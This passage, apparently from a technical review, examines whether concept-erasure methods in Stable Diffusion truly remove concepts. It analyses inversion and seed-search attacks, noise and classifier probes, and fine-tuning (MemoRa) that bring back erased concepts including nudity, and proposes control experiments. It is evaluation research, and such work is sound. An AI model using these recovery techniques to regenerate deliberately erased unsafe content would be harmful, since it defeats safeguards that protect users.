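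The paper's other trials fit this explanation. When Rusanovsky and colleagues sampled ten latents from the narrow distribution the encoder gives for a picture, the resulting seeds were practically identical. Adding strong noise to the latents gave a cosine distance of 0.80, but PSNR fell to 13.1 dB. Starting the decoder search from random latents gave 31.9 dB and a cosine distance of 0.54. So the search can start from meaningless noise and still reach distinct seeds that rebuild the picture well.

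The original model's cosine distances equal or nearly equal those of the erased models for every concept except nudity, where EraseDiff's is somewhat lower. This similarity could mean that the variety comes from a decoder that all the models share, or that erasure left the relevant part of the denoiser untouched. The experiment is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the search for single seeds.

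Counting seeds also can't measure probability mass. The interval from 1.000 to 1.001 contains infinitely many seeds but only 0.024% of the mass. All the seeds in this experiment lead to roughly the same picture, which any model has a negligible chance of generating. The probability a model gives to churches is the total over all possible pictures of churches.

### Counting pictures from random seeds

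The standard test with random seeds already estimates how much probability the model gives the concept for the prompt used. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts that name the concept, generating 1,500 images per model. The test included Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the sampler away from a concept without changing the weights. The figures are percentages of images in which a detector found the concept. A dash marks a combination that Zhu did not report.

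| Model | Nudity | Churches | Garbage trucks | Parachutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| SLD | 85.5 | 100 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| UCE | 16.4 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 21.4 |
| ESD | 9.8 | – | – | – |
| RECE | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For objects, Zhu counted an image if the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses, a lenient standard that may raise the rates.

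Models that look alike under inversion differ in these numbers. In the nudity experiment of Rusanovsky and colleagues, UCE and the original model had the same relative distance, and ESD's was only slightly higher. By Zhu's count, UCE had lost about four fifths of the original model's mass and ESD almost nine tenths. TINA+ recovered nudity from both UCE and RECE in more than 90% of cases, yet random seeds produced it about twelve times as often with UCE as with RECE. The teams may have used different copies of the models, and TINA+ ran without a prompt, so the comparison is approximate. It still shows that inversion can recover a concept at a high rate from models that give it very different probabilities.

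The rate also depends on the prompt. On 931 less explicit prompts, Zhu's rate for the original model was 19.7%. The rate fell from 85.5% to 14.1% for SLD and from 9.8% to 1.9% for ESD, while it stayed at 1.4% for RECE. Comparisons of probability mass therefore have to use the same prompt. A fair comparison with TINA+ would count churches in random images generated with the null text, though even the original model may rarely draw one under that condition.

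Testing an erased model on too few seeds can make it look safe. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), standard erasure methods left the concept in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images. The researchers then changed only the seed for prompts that had produced nothing forbidden with a benchmark's fixed seed, and the concept came back in up to 55% of images. They attribute this to most methods training on uniformly drawn seeds, which often don't produce the concept and so give the edit little to correct.

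Their remedy gives each seed a weight that grows with a classifier's confidence that its image shows the concept. To scale the weights, they average this confidence over random seeds:

$$Z_\theta(c)=\mathbb E_{z_T\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[A_\theta(z_T,c)\big]$$

$A_\theta$ is the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1. If the classifier output only 0 or 1, $Z_\theta$ would be the probability mass, so the method estimates this mass while it erases the concept. Across four methods, it reduced the number of images with the concept by 61.4% on average.

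Both studies use seeds that were not fitted to a target picture. Their results, like the pictures that CCE recovers, are therefore better evidence than rebuilt pictures that a model can still generate an erased concept.

Counting generated images can miss a concept when its probability is very small. Zhu found no golf balls in 1,500 images from a RECE model, which means the rate is at most about 0.2%. In the one-dimensional example, 1,500 draws would miss the remaining churches about 70% of the time.

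### Measuring what counting misses

To reach rarer events, Zhu adds a small correction to the predicted noise at every step and searches for the weakest set of corrections that brings the concept back. Two image-recognition networks must both detect the concept. In theory, the smallest average amount of correction needed to steer a random sampling process to the concept equals the negative logarithm of the concept's probability. Zhu's method uses a deterministic sampler and a limited search, so the amounts it finds are only rough estimates.

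For nudity, the costs were 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. These costs rank the methods correctly, but their sizes are far off. RECE's measured rate of 1.4% corresponds to a cost of 4.3, whereas a true cost of 224.5 would make nudity practically impossible. Zhu therefore relies only on the ranking. In all 18 comparisons between methods that erased the same concept, the model with the higher cost produced the concept less often, but 11 of these comparisons included SLD, whose cost was near zero. A much simpler measure, the size of the change in the weights, predicted the order about as well.

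The same corrections could in principle yield a calibrated probability. Zhu steers the sampler toward a rare event, then gives each result less weight the more steering it needed. In a two-dimensional test, this gave a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary draws. Zhu has not shown that such estimates work for Stable Diffusion.

**Perturbing inverted seeds** would show whether a working seed is an isolated point. Given an inverted seed $z$ and fresh random noise $\eta$, one could generate pictures from

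$$z'=\sqrt{1-s^2}\,z+s\,\eta$$

and raise $s$ from 0 to 1. At 0, the model gets the inverted seed, and at 1, it gets an ordinary random one. The length stays near 128 throughout if $z$ has a normal length. The concept's rate would start near the recovery rate and end at the ordinary rate for the prompt, and the value of $s$ at which it fell would show how closely the picture depends on the fitted seed. Running the original model alongside would show how much of the drop is due to erasure.

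*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) describes a neighborhood check of this sort for seeds that produce distorted pictures. The seeds passed several tests of normality, and nearby seeds gave similar distortions, so they formed connected regions. Random sampling also produced such pictures. The inverted seeds in these erasure studies have not been checked in a comparable way, and they may not always pass, because Zeng and colleagues often got corrupted faces from points halfway between a true seed and a recovered one.

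Even a robust seed would not show that the model gives the concept much probability. Suppose the concept survived every change that kept the cosine similarity with the original seed above 0.5. A random seed would fall within even this wide neighborhood with a probability of only about $10^{-1000}$. Perturbing a seed can show that it is fragile, but estimating the concept's probability still requires random draws or a method for rare events.

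**Comparing full image likelihoods** could put a lower limit on the remaining mass. Let $m_o$ and $m_e$ be the concept's mass in the original and erased models, and take the average over concept images from the original model. Then

$$\log\frac{m_o}{m_e}\le\mathbb E\big[\log p_o(z_0)-\log p_e(z_0)\big]$$

Jensen's inequality implies that if the average log-density of the old pictures fell by only 2, the erased model would have to keep at least $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of the concept's original probability. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because small changes in brickwork or lighting could lower the density of the old pictures even if the model still drew new churches.

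One can also approximate such differences without inversion. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares an unlearned diffusion model with one trained only on the data the unlearned model was supposed to keep. The method adds the same noise to a picture for both denoisers, takes the difference between their squared errors, and sums it over noise levels with suitable weights. It assumes the usual bound on the likelihood is about equally loose for both models. The same calculation could compare an erased model with the original. The inversion studies report recovery rates and the density of seeds, but none computes the second term of the change-of-variables formula.

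### Is complete erasure intractable?

Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because so many seeds can produce its pictures. They found 1,000 seeds for the garbage truck and suspect there are more. They ask whether making all such seeds produce different pictures would be necessary or sufficient for forgetting.

Redirecting the seeds of one garbage truck picture wouldn't be enough to erase the concept, because the model could still produce every other truck. Whether redirecting them is necessary depends on what erasure has to achieve. If erasure means that no seed can produce the picture, it is probably impossible, since exact inversion finds a seed that reproduces the picture whatever the model's weights are. Even a model never trained on garbage trucks could fail that test.

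The demand is more reasonable if it covers only likely seeds. The experiment shows that nine existing methods didn't meet it, by a measure on which the original model gets similar results, but it doesn't show that the demand can't be met. The number of seeds isn't an obstacle in itself, because an edit changes the pictures from all seeds at once, without anyone having to find and redirect each one.

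*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) sketches a related proof that an erased model which keeps some trace of a concept will produce it with a probability above zero if the sampler adds random noise. The result sets no useful minimum for that probability, because Gaussian noise can reach every region, including regions so unlikely that billions of draws would miss them.

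Zhu's counts show that existing edits already get partway to the goal of making a concept rare. RECE reduced parachutes and garbage trucks from nearly every image to about one in 77. That is too many for a service that generates millions of pictures, and inversion may still rebuild a chosen parachute from the same weights. But a list of working seeds, however long, can't show how much further the rate could fall.

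## Would a network that never learned the concept pass the same test?

Even an untrained network can pass the test. For TINA+, Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures through a denoiser with random weights, and a classifier detected the concept in many of the rebuilt pictures. They then added a constraint that made this network fail. The inversion studies do not include a harder control, a model fully trained on pictures without the concept. An experiment with a model trained only on dogs suggests that such a model might pass.

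### A denoiser that always outputs zero

The simplest network without knowledge predicts zero noise for every input. The noise term in the backward step then disappears, and each step of inversion just shrinks the latent:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}$$

The sampler divides by the same factor on the way back, which enlarges the latent again. With $\alpha_0=1$, the factors combine over the whole chain into

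$$z_T=\sqrt{\alpha_T}\;z_0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}=z_0$$

Sampling therefore returns exactly the latent that was inverted. Even plain DDIM inversion makes no error here, because the noise predictions at $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ are both zero. Only the encoder and decoder limit the quality of the reconstructed image, whatever it shows.

The seed is just a scaled-down copy of the picture's latent. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, $\alpha_T$ is about 0.0047, so inversion shrinks the latent to about 7% of its length. A latent of length 128 would give a seed of length 9, while almost all random seeds have a length close to 128.

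By raw likelihood, this is an excellent seed. Its NLL is about 15,090, compared with 23,250 for random noise, so its density is about $e^{8150}$ times higher. The relative distance used by Rusanovsky and colleagues would miss the problem too. Church seeds and photograph seeds would all score close to 15,090, so both sets would be equally far from random noise and the ratio would be 1.0, which on their scale means the model has not forgotten churches. Only the absolute distance would look wrong, at about 8,150 units, because the seeds of erased concepts in their experiments with real models are between about 290 and 1,450 units from random noise.

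### What an untrained network rebuilds

Xiang and colleagues ran the experiment with a randomly initialized copy of Stable Diffusion's denoiser. They inverted 50 Van Gogh pictures and 50 pictures of Taylor Swift under the null text, then used the same network to generate pictures from the resulting seeds. Since this denoiser has learned nothing, every recovery is a false positive. The table also gives the distance between the rebuilt picture and the target according to DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgments of similarity, with lower values for more similar pictures.

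| Inversion method | Van Gogh: recovery | Van Gogh: distance | Taylor Swift: recovery | Taylor Swift: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM | 48% | 0.212 | 86% | 0.164 |
| TINA | 60% | 0.181 | 88% | 0.140 |
| TINA with a partly noised start | 28% | 0.270 | 60% | 0.256 |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0.493 | 0% | 0.625 |

TINA reconstructs the images somewhat more accurately than plain inversion. Exact inversion works whatever the network's weights are, so a more accurate method is more likely to give a false positive.

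The random network seems to behave like a zero denoiser, though it isn't literally one. Its latents lose length as the noise level rises, whereas latents on the original Stable Diffusion gain length. The random network's noise predictions are probably too small to replace the length that each step removes.

Part of the gap between Van Gogh and Taylor Swift comes from how the researchers chose the target pictures. For Swift, they kept only pictures in which the celebrity detector recognized her, so perfect reconstructions would score 100%. They describe no such selection for Van Gogh, and the style classifier may miss his style even in some of the targets.

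The random network, which was never trained on paintings, scored 60% for Van Gogh. TINA's scores on the eight erased models ranged from 44% to 80%, with six between 70% and 74%. With 50 pictures per model, a gap of 10 to 14 points could easily be chance, so only SPM's 80% gives even weak evidence of scoring higher than the random network.

In the TINA paper, Xiang and colleagues called successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. Their own random-network control refutes that inference, because reconstruction also succeeds when the network has no such knowledge. The erased models may still have the knowledge, but the Van Gogh rates can't establish whether they do. In TINA+, they accept that a recognizable picture is not enough evidence. They still conclude that current methods mostly hide concepts, but now on the basis of the constrained version of the test.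 They report the random-network control only for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, so the false-positive rates for nudity and objects are unknown.

The result also affects studies that used plain inversion. Weng and colleagues recovered objects in more than 90% of cases with plain DDIM inversion under the null text. The same procedure recovered Swift from random weights in 86% of cases. Weng and colleagues used a different detector and different objects, so their false-positive rate could be higher or lower, but they didn't measure it. Their results with transferred seeds are less affected by this problem.

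*Memory Self-Regeneration* uses DDIM inversion to classify erasure methods. A method has caused only "short-term forgetting" if the forbidden picture reappears, and the forgetting is "long-term" if the inverted latents differ from the original model's. By the first criterion, the random network would count as a case of short-term forgetting, even though it never learned the concept.

### Keeping the latents long enough

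TINA+ adds a check on each latent's energy, meaning its squared length $\|z_t\|^2$. When training mixes noise into a clean latent $z_0$ with $D$ entries, the energy at step $t$ has the mean and variance

$$m_t=\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\alpha_t)D$$

$$v_t=2(1-\alpha_t)^2D+4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2$$

The mean moves from the energy of the clean latent toward $D$, which is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The procedure has four steps:

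1. Skip the first 10% of inversion, or five of 50 steps. Mix fresh random noise into $z_0$ at the level of the fifth step and begin there.
2. At each later step, make the standard estimate of $z_t$ and calculate how far its energy lies from the mean, in standard deviations: $r_t=(\|z_t\|^2-m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$.
3. If $r_t$ is below −10, add a penalty of $(-r_t-10)^2$. A score of −12 costs 4, while a score of −9 or +50 costs nothing.
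4. Adjust $z_t$ with 25 gradient steps to reduce the sum of this penalty and TINA's fixed-point loss, recalculating both each time.

The partly noised start avoids the region near the clean latent, where $v_t$ is so tiny that a small numerical error produces a huge score. The penalty ignores latents that are too long because Xiang and colleagues saw the random network fail by making them too short. They also didn't want to force every score to zero, since even good inversions of the original model deviate from the mean.

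At the last noise level, the mean energy is about 16,370 and its standard deviation is about 181. The penalty begins when the energy falls below roughly 14,560, or a seed length of about 121. The zero denoiser's seed would score about −90.

The zero denoiser also shows why the penalty works on a network of this kind. For that network, the backward equation has only one solution at each step, and it is short. A longer latent doesn't satisfy the equation, and sampling magnifies the error. The sampler multiplies every seed by about 15, so a seed of length 121 would end as a latent of length 1,770, which is nothing like the latent of a picture. The optimizer therefore can't find a seed that has normal length and also returns accurately to the target.

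With the full method, false recoveries fell to 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. Recovery from erased models stayed high, at 46% to 74% for Van Gogh. On the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty had no effect because the latents already had enough energy after the partly noised start.

Xiang and colleagues considered running the inversion without the penalty and rejecting bad results afterwards. They preferred to build the check into the search because rejection would still leave a recognizable picture from a network that never learned the concept. This is also fairer to the model being tested, since the optimizer can look for a longer seed that works.

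The gap between 0% and 46% or more is evidence that the erased models differ from an untrained network, which they were bound to do because each started as a fully trained model and still draws other things well. An auditor needs to know whether a model retains the erased concept, and an untrained network can't provide a baseline for that.

### A network can pass the length check without knowledge

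The energy check measures only length, so it's possible to construct a network that passes it without knowing anything about pictures. Suppose the denoiser outputs the same array $b$ for every input, where $b$ is one draw of random noise fixed in advance. Its prediction never changes, so inversion is again exact, and the latent at each step is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;b$$

Training uses this same formula to mix noise into a picture, so the energy is normal at every noise level, the score stays near zero, and the seed has a length of about 128. Sampling still returns $z_0$ exactly. If TINA+ used only the energy penalty, this network would pass.

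Other tests would catch it easily. The seeds of two different pictures would be almost identical, because both would consist mainly of $b$. Random seeds would produce only noise, so counting how many of them produce pictures would show that the network can't generate any.

The partly noised start also makes this network fail the test. The fresh noise that TINA+ adds at the beginning differs from $b$, and the network can't remove it, so the rebuilt picture is grainy. This suggests that the start does more than avoid an unstable region. Inversion never traces the last part of the path back to the clean picture, so the network has to remove real noise there without a seed fitted to help it. In the experiment with random weights, the partly noised start alone cut false recoveries from 60% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 88% to 60% for Swift, which fits this explanation. Xiang and colleagues don't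 report results for the penalty without the start, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from each.

This noise is fairly easy to remove because its standard deviation is only about 0.3, while the latent's entries are typically around 1 in size. A network could probably remove it using what it has learned about edges and surfaces in general, without having learned what a church looks like.

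The tolerance is also wide, since ten standard deviations at the last noise level equal about 905 NLL units. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' experiments, the seeds of the erased concept lie closer than that to random noise for 40 of the 42 pairs of method and concept. One of the two exceptions is EraseDiff on nudity, where the seeds are too long, but the penalty does not apply to excess length. The check would therefore reject few of their results, at least judging by the final seeds.

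Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty around one kind of failure, then tested it on a network that fails in that way. A harder test would rescale the random network's outputs to the size of real noise so that its latents no longer shrink. Other options include randomizing only some layers of a trained model or training a network on pictures of something else.

### What does a trained model do with unfamiliar pictures?

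Training on different pictures would be the most informative of these controls. Any well-trained denoiser predicts noise of roughly the right size, whatever pictures it learned from, so its latents should keep a nearly normal length and the energy penalty would have little to correct. The penalty separates trained networks from untrained ones, but there is no clear reason why it would separate a model that learned what churches look like from one that didn't.

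The closest existing experiment supports this concern. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used plain DDIM inversion to find seeds for other kinds of pictures in a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. The table gives the average absolute error of the rebuilt pictures and the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling each group's seeds from the dogs' seeds. The seed lengths are calculated from the distances and angles they report. A random seed for this model has a length of 443.

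| Pictures | Reconstruction error | Seed length | Seeds told apart from dogs' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | 431 | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 433 | 97% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 433 | 99% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 432 | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 436 | 100% |

The dog model rebuilds churches almost exactly as well as dogs, and galaxies slightly better. The church seeds are a little closer to normal length than the dog seeds. In Stable Diffusion, the same relative shortfall in length would give an energy score of about −4 or −5, well within TINA+'s tolerance. A tester could not tell from picture quality or seed length which kind of picture the model had learned.

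The two settings differ in important ways. The dog model works on pixels and takes no text. Zhu and colleagues didn't use TINA+, and they measured pixel errors rather than running a concept detector. But we would expect their result if a denoiser mostly learns general visual skills. A picture of a church is made of edges, shadows and textures that also occur in other pictures. Knowing what churches look like is largely knowing how these parts usually fit together, and an inverted seed may supply that arrangement.

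The seeds do differ, because the linear classifier told church seeds from dog seeds 99% of the time. This could mean that the model had learned one group and not the other. The difference could also come from traces of color and layout, since Zhu and colleagues saw faint features of the pictures in the inverted seeds. Running the same classifier on seeds from a model trained on both groups would help separate these explanations.

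Adding randomness to the sampler may give a better test. When Zhu and colleagues did this with seeds from human faces, the pictures became more like dogs as the randomness increased, because the fresh noise reduced the seed's influence and increased that of the model's training. Researchers could run the same procedure with church seeds on both an erased model and the original. If the churches survived equally well in both, that would be stronger evidence of retained knowledge than an exact reconstruction.

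They also generated new pictures of unfamiliar subjects without changing the model's weights, by searching between inverted seeds and draws from a normal distribution fitted to them. This took 1,000 example pictures per subject, and the method discarded about 84% of the candidate seeds. So even finding a region of working seeds around an inverted one doesn't prove the model learned the concept in training.

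#### The missing control

The decisive control would compare three models: one trained with churches, one trained on the same data without them, and an edited version of the first. Researchers would invert the same church pictures through all three. If the model trained without churches recovered 20% of the pictures and the edited one recovered 90%, the edit would have left some knowledge of churches behind. If both recovered 90%, the test could not show whether the edited model had kept any.

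Training Stable Diffusion twice would be very expensive, but a small model would be enough for a first test. Fan and colleagues already retrained one without airplanes, and nobody seems to have inverted airplane pictures through it. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could serve as a rough control for nudity, though it evidently has some ability to draw nudity despite its filtered training data.

The TINA experiments offered an even easier option. Xiang and colleagues tested PixArt on parachutes because, they explain, that model can't generate a tench. They could have inverted their tench pictures through the unedited PixArt. A high recovery rate would have suggested that a model can pass the test without being able to draw the concept. It wouldn't have proved that a network that never learned the concept would pass, because PixArt may have learned something about how a tench looks even though it can't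 draw one on request.

Whether a model never trained on churches *should* fail the test depends on how memory is defined. Rusanovsky and colleagues include generalization in their definition. By that definition, the dog model could "remember" churches, and an edit might have to damage a model's general ability to process pictures before it counted as erasure. A developer who wants to remove what a model learned about churches from training needs a test that would classify a model without that training as successfully erased.

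### The scrambled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues considered whether inversion is too powerful and tried it on a picture that no model would have learned. They cut a church picture into 8 × 8 patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model with churches erased. They then regenerated the shuffled picture from its seed and put the patches back in order. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church", a measure of how well a picture matches a text, fell by only 10%.

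They acknowledge that the model's ability to handle such a strange picture seems to conflict with the goal of erasure. But they argue that their analysis still works, because the scrambled picture did worse on both measures. Its seed had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church, and its reconstruction reached only 15 dB.

The likelihood result only weakly supports this. The scrambled picture's seed lies about 640 units, or seven standard deviations, above the average for random noise, which would be very unusual for a random draw. But in the same study, the parachute seeds from the *original* model, before parachutes were erased, lie about 670 units from random noise. A score of this size is therefore normal for inverted pictures of familiar things.

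The PSNR of 15 dB is better evidence, since it is far below the study's threshold of 25 dB. But the denoiser may not cause all of the loss. The shuffled patches create sharp borders throughout the picture, which the encoder and decoder may handle badly. Encoding and decoding the scrambled picture without running the denoiser would show how much they contribute, but the study doesn't report this, or a result for the original model on the same picture.

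Even if the denoiser causes the whole loss, the test shows only that inversion can fail on a very unnatural picture. A photograph of an ordinary church is much easier for a model that has never seen a church, because it has the same smooth surfaces and continuous lines as other photographs. The dog model's results show how different the two cases can be. A better test would use many natural pictures of things the model has probably never seen, instead of one scrambled picture.

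### Do activation clusters show stored knowledge?

The activations that 200 inverted seeds produced in the erased models clustered by object, but the seeds themselves did not. Xiang and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in the picture, then plotted them and the seeds with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other.

Xiang and colleagues wrote in the TINA paper that this confirms that the forbidden knowledge persists. In TINA+, they more carefully call the clusters consistent with the activation of remaining concept-related representations. The change is justified, partly because each object's seeds went through a different edited model.

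The researchers adjusted each seed until it produced a particular picture of a church or a fish, so the seed itself may contain information about the concept. The argument assumes that it doesn't, and that the network must therefore add it. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes the result of accurate DDIM inversion as a starting point that contains all the features of the source image. The t-SNE map only shows that these features don't dominate the distances between arrays of 16,384 numbers. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples could still find them, as it did with the seeds from the dog model.

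The network may therefore only make the seed's content easier to see. A denoiser with general visual skills has to respond differently to a parachute against the sky and a truck on a street, because it must separate each from noise. Averaging its responses over positions would then bring out colors and textures, which pictures of the same object tend to share. Parachute pictures would therefore cluster even if the model had never learned what a parachute is.

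Shi and colleagues' test has a similar problem, because it adds activation directions taken from the original model. They acknowledge that the erased model might be synthesizing the concept from the information these directions supply. As a control, they put the same values on randomly chosen features. In a model with cats erased by ESD-x, the real directions brought back the cat in 74% of images and the random ones in none. This shows that not just any disturbance of that size would work, but the successful directions could still supply part of the concept.

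A useful control for the clusters would be to run all 200 seeds through each of four networks: an erased model, the original, a network with random weights, and a model trained without images of the four objects. Because each seed was fitted to a particular model, the researchers would also need to repeat the inversion for each network and compare the new activations. If the model trained without the objects produced equally clear clusters, the clusters would reflect the pictures in the seeds. If its clusters were much weaker than the erased model's, that would be evidence that the erased model retained some information specific to those objects.

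## Do other tests of the same erasure methods agree?

Tests that don't require a model to rebuild a supplied picture agree with inversion about some erasure methods but not others. Nearly every test recovers the concepts erased by ESD. Inversion also recovers most concepts erased by STEREO, AdvUnlearn and Scissorhands, but other tests recover far less. In a few of these cases, how the method edits the model shows which test is misleading.

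### Two ways an edit could work

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a concept. One is to disturb guidance, the process by which the prompt steers the picture. The other is to lower the unconditional likelihood of the concept, meaning how often it would appear without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

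$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c)=\log p_\theta(z_0)+\log p_\theta(c\mid z_0)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the unconditional log-likelihood of a picture's latent, and the second is the model's estimate of how well the picture fits the prompt. An edit that destroys the concept lowers the first term, whereas one that only disturbs guidance changes the second and would leave churches as common as before in unprompted pictures.

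Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, using Stable Diffusion v1.4. Five of the methods are UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two variants of ESD. The sixth, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at denoising them. The seventh, the task-vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

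Counting the churches in images generated with the null text as the prompt would directly measure the model's unconditional likelihood of generating a church. Lu and colleagues instead infer the type of erasure from several probes, most of which start from the concept's name.

### Extra noise and a guiding classifier

The simplest probe adds more random noise to the latent after every denoising step than ordinary random samplers do. Lu and colleagues made 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and used CLIP to pick the one that best matched the concept.

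Another probe uses a small classifier, trained on latents at different noise levels, to estimate whether the current latent contains the concept. At each step, the sampler moves the latent in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. An online summary of the conference version gives the results for this probe, alone and combined with extra noise.

The table shows the percentage of images in which an image classifier recognized the erased object. The last column gives the same measure for unerased concepts. A dash marks a missing figure.

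| Method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | Guiding classifier | Both | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | – | – | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |

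Picking the best of 24 images explains some of the increase seen with extra noise. A model that drew the concept in 1% of independent attempts would draw it at least once in 21% of sets of 24, not far below the 27.7% for ESD-u. But Lu and colleagues also tried a standard random sampler, which recovered the object in 13.0% of cases for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. If those rates come from single images, ordinary sampling noise is enough to bring back many erased objects.

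That would be odd behavior for an unedited model. According to Yang Song and colleagues' theory, random and deterministic sampling should produce a concept about equally often if the denoiser's predictions at all noise levels fit a single distribution of pictures. An erasure edit can break this consistency, and the deterministic path may then miss churches even though nearby predictions still lead to them.

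The extra-noise probe is good evidence of retained knowledge because it supplies so little information about the concept. Choosing one image out of 24 conveys at most 4.6 bits, and the prompt contains only the concept's name. A network that had never learned what a church looks like could hardly generate one from that.

The guiding classifier helps much more, because it was trained to recognize the concept's latents and corrects the picture at every step. Even so, it can't make every network draw the object. Models erased with gradient ascent score only 3.7%, although they still draw other concepts about half the time. It is unknown how a model that never learned the concept would score.

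Gradient ascent and STEREO resist these probes best, and they also damage unrelated concepts most. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods destroy the erased concept, whereas they think UCE and ESD make the model avoid it. The pattern fits their explanation, but a model that has become worse at generating images in general will also fail more often when a probe is used to recover a particular object.

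### Watching a concept disappear

Lu and colleagues also generated pictures at different stages of erasure and tracked how far the pictures' average CLIP embedding moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the pictures moved steadily away and often settled on one substitute. ESD's pictures changed more abruptly, became more varied, and then changed little as the edit grew stronger. They interpret the steady movement as destruction of the concept and ESD's pattern as avoidance of it.

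The training objectives could produce the same shapes. ESD trains toward a fixed target computed from the frozen original model, so its pictures should stop changing once it gets close. Gradient ascent has no such target and keeps increasing the loss for as long as it runs. With the task-vector method, a stronger edit moves the weights further along the same line. The tracking is therefore better evidence of how each edit proceeds than of what is left at the end. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit which only avoids the concept can also settle on a consistent substitute.

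### New pictures from interpolated seeds

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (October 2025) introduces MemoRa, a method that uses inversion to make training pictures:

1. Take a few pictures of the erased concept, three pairs in the main nudity experiment, and invert them through the erased model with DDIM inversion.
2. Interpolate between the two latents of each pair and let the erased model turn the intermediate latents into new pictures.
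3. Train a small low-rank adapter on the results, leaving the model's own weights fixed.
4. Generate images with ordinary prompts and count how many show the concept.

The interpolation follows an arc instead of a straight line. The point halfway between two perpendicular seeds of length 128 has a length of about 91 on the straight line, well outside the typical set, but stays at 128 on the arc. For two latents $z$ and $z'$ of equal length with an angle $\omega$ between them, the point a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along is

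$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,z+\frac{\sin(\lambda\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,z'$$

Polowczyk and colleagues report that the arc raised ESD's recovery from 67.0% to 68.3%. This is weak evidence for the arc, because 67.0% is consistent with a set of 118 prompts and 68.3% with a set of 142. Their example pictures are better evidence, since the straight line often gave blurred or distorted images.

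A picture made from an interpolated latent is stronger evidence than a copy. Inversion fits each original latent to one picture but doesn't fit the intermediate latents to anything, so the model has to make a coherent picture from them. This can fail, as Zeng and colleagues saw when points halfway between two working seeds gave corrupted faces.

But the new pictures still derive from the supplied ones. The dog model of Zhu, Wu and colleagues also produced new pictures of unfamiliar subjects when they searched between inverted seeds. MemoRa supplies more of the picture by stopping inversion early, at step 35. On the usual 50-step schedule of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the latent at that point still contains the picture at about 29% of its original strength, compared with 7% at the end. The recovery rate was 58.5% when inversion stopped at step 45 and 62.7% when it stopped at step 40, so recovery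 seems to improve when the latents contain more of the original picture.

#### Nudity before and after

The final count uses no supplied picture, although the adapter was trained on some. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a model's pictures of everyday scenes differ statistically from real photographs. A lower FID is better, and the original model scores 17.0.

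| Method | Nudity before | Nudity after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 88.0% | 93.0% | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| SPM | 54.9% | 81.0% | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| UCE | 21.8% | 36.6% | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| ESD | 20.4% | 68.3% | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| MACE | 9.2% | 24.7% | 18.1 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 24.7% | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 9.2% | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 7.0% | 233 | 59.0 |
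| Scissorhands | 0% | 0% | 129 | 118 |

The same small amount of training more than triples ESD's rate but leaves Scissorhands' unchanged. UCE's rate is close to ESD's before this training but differs widely from it afterward.

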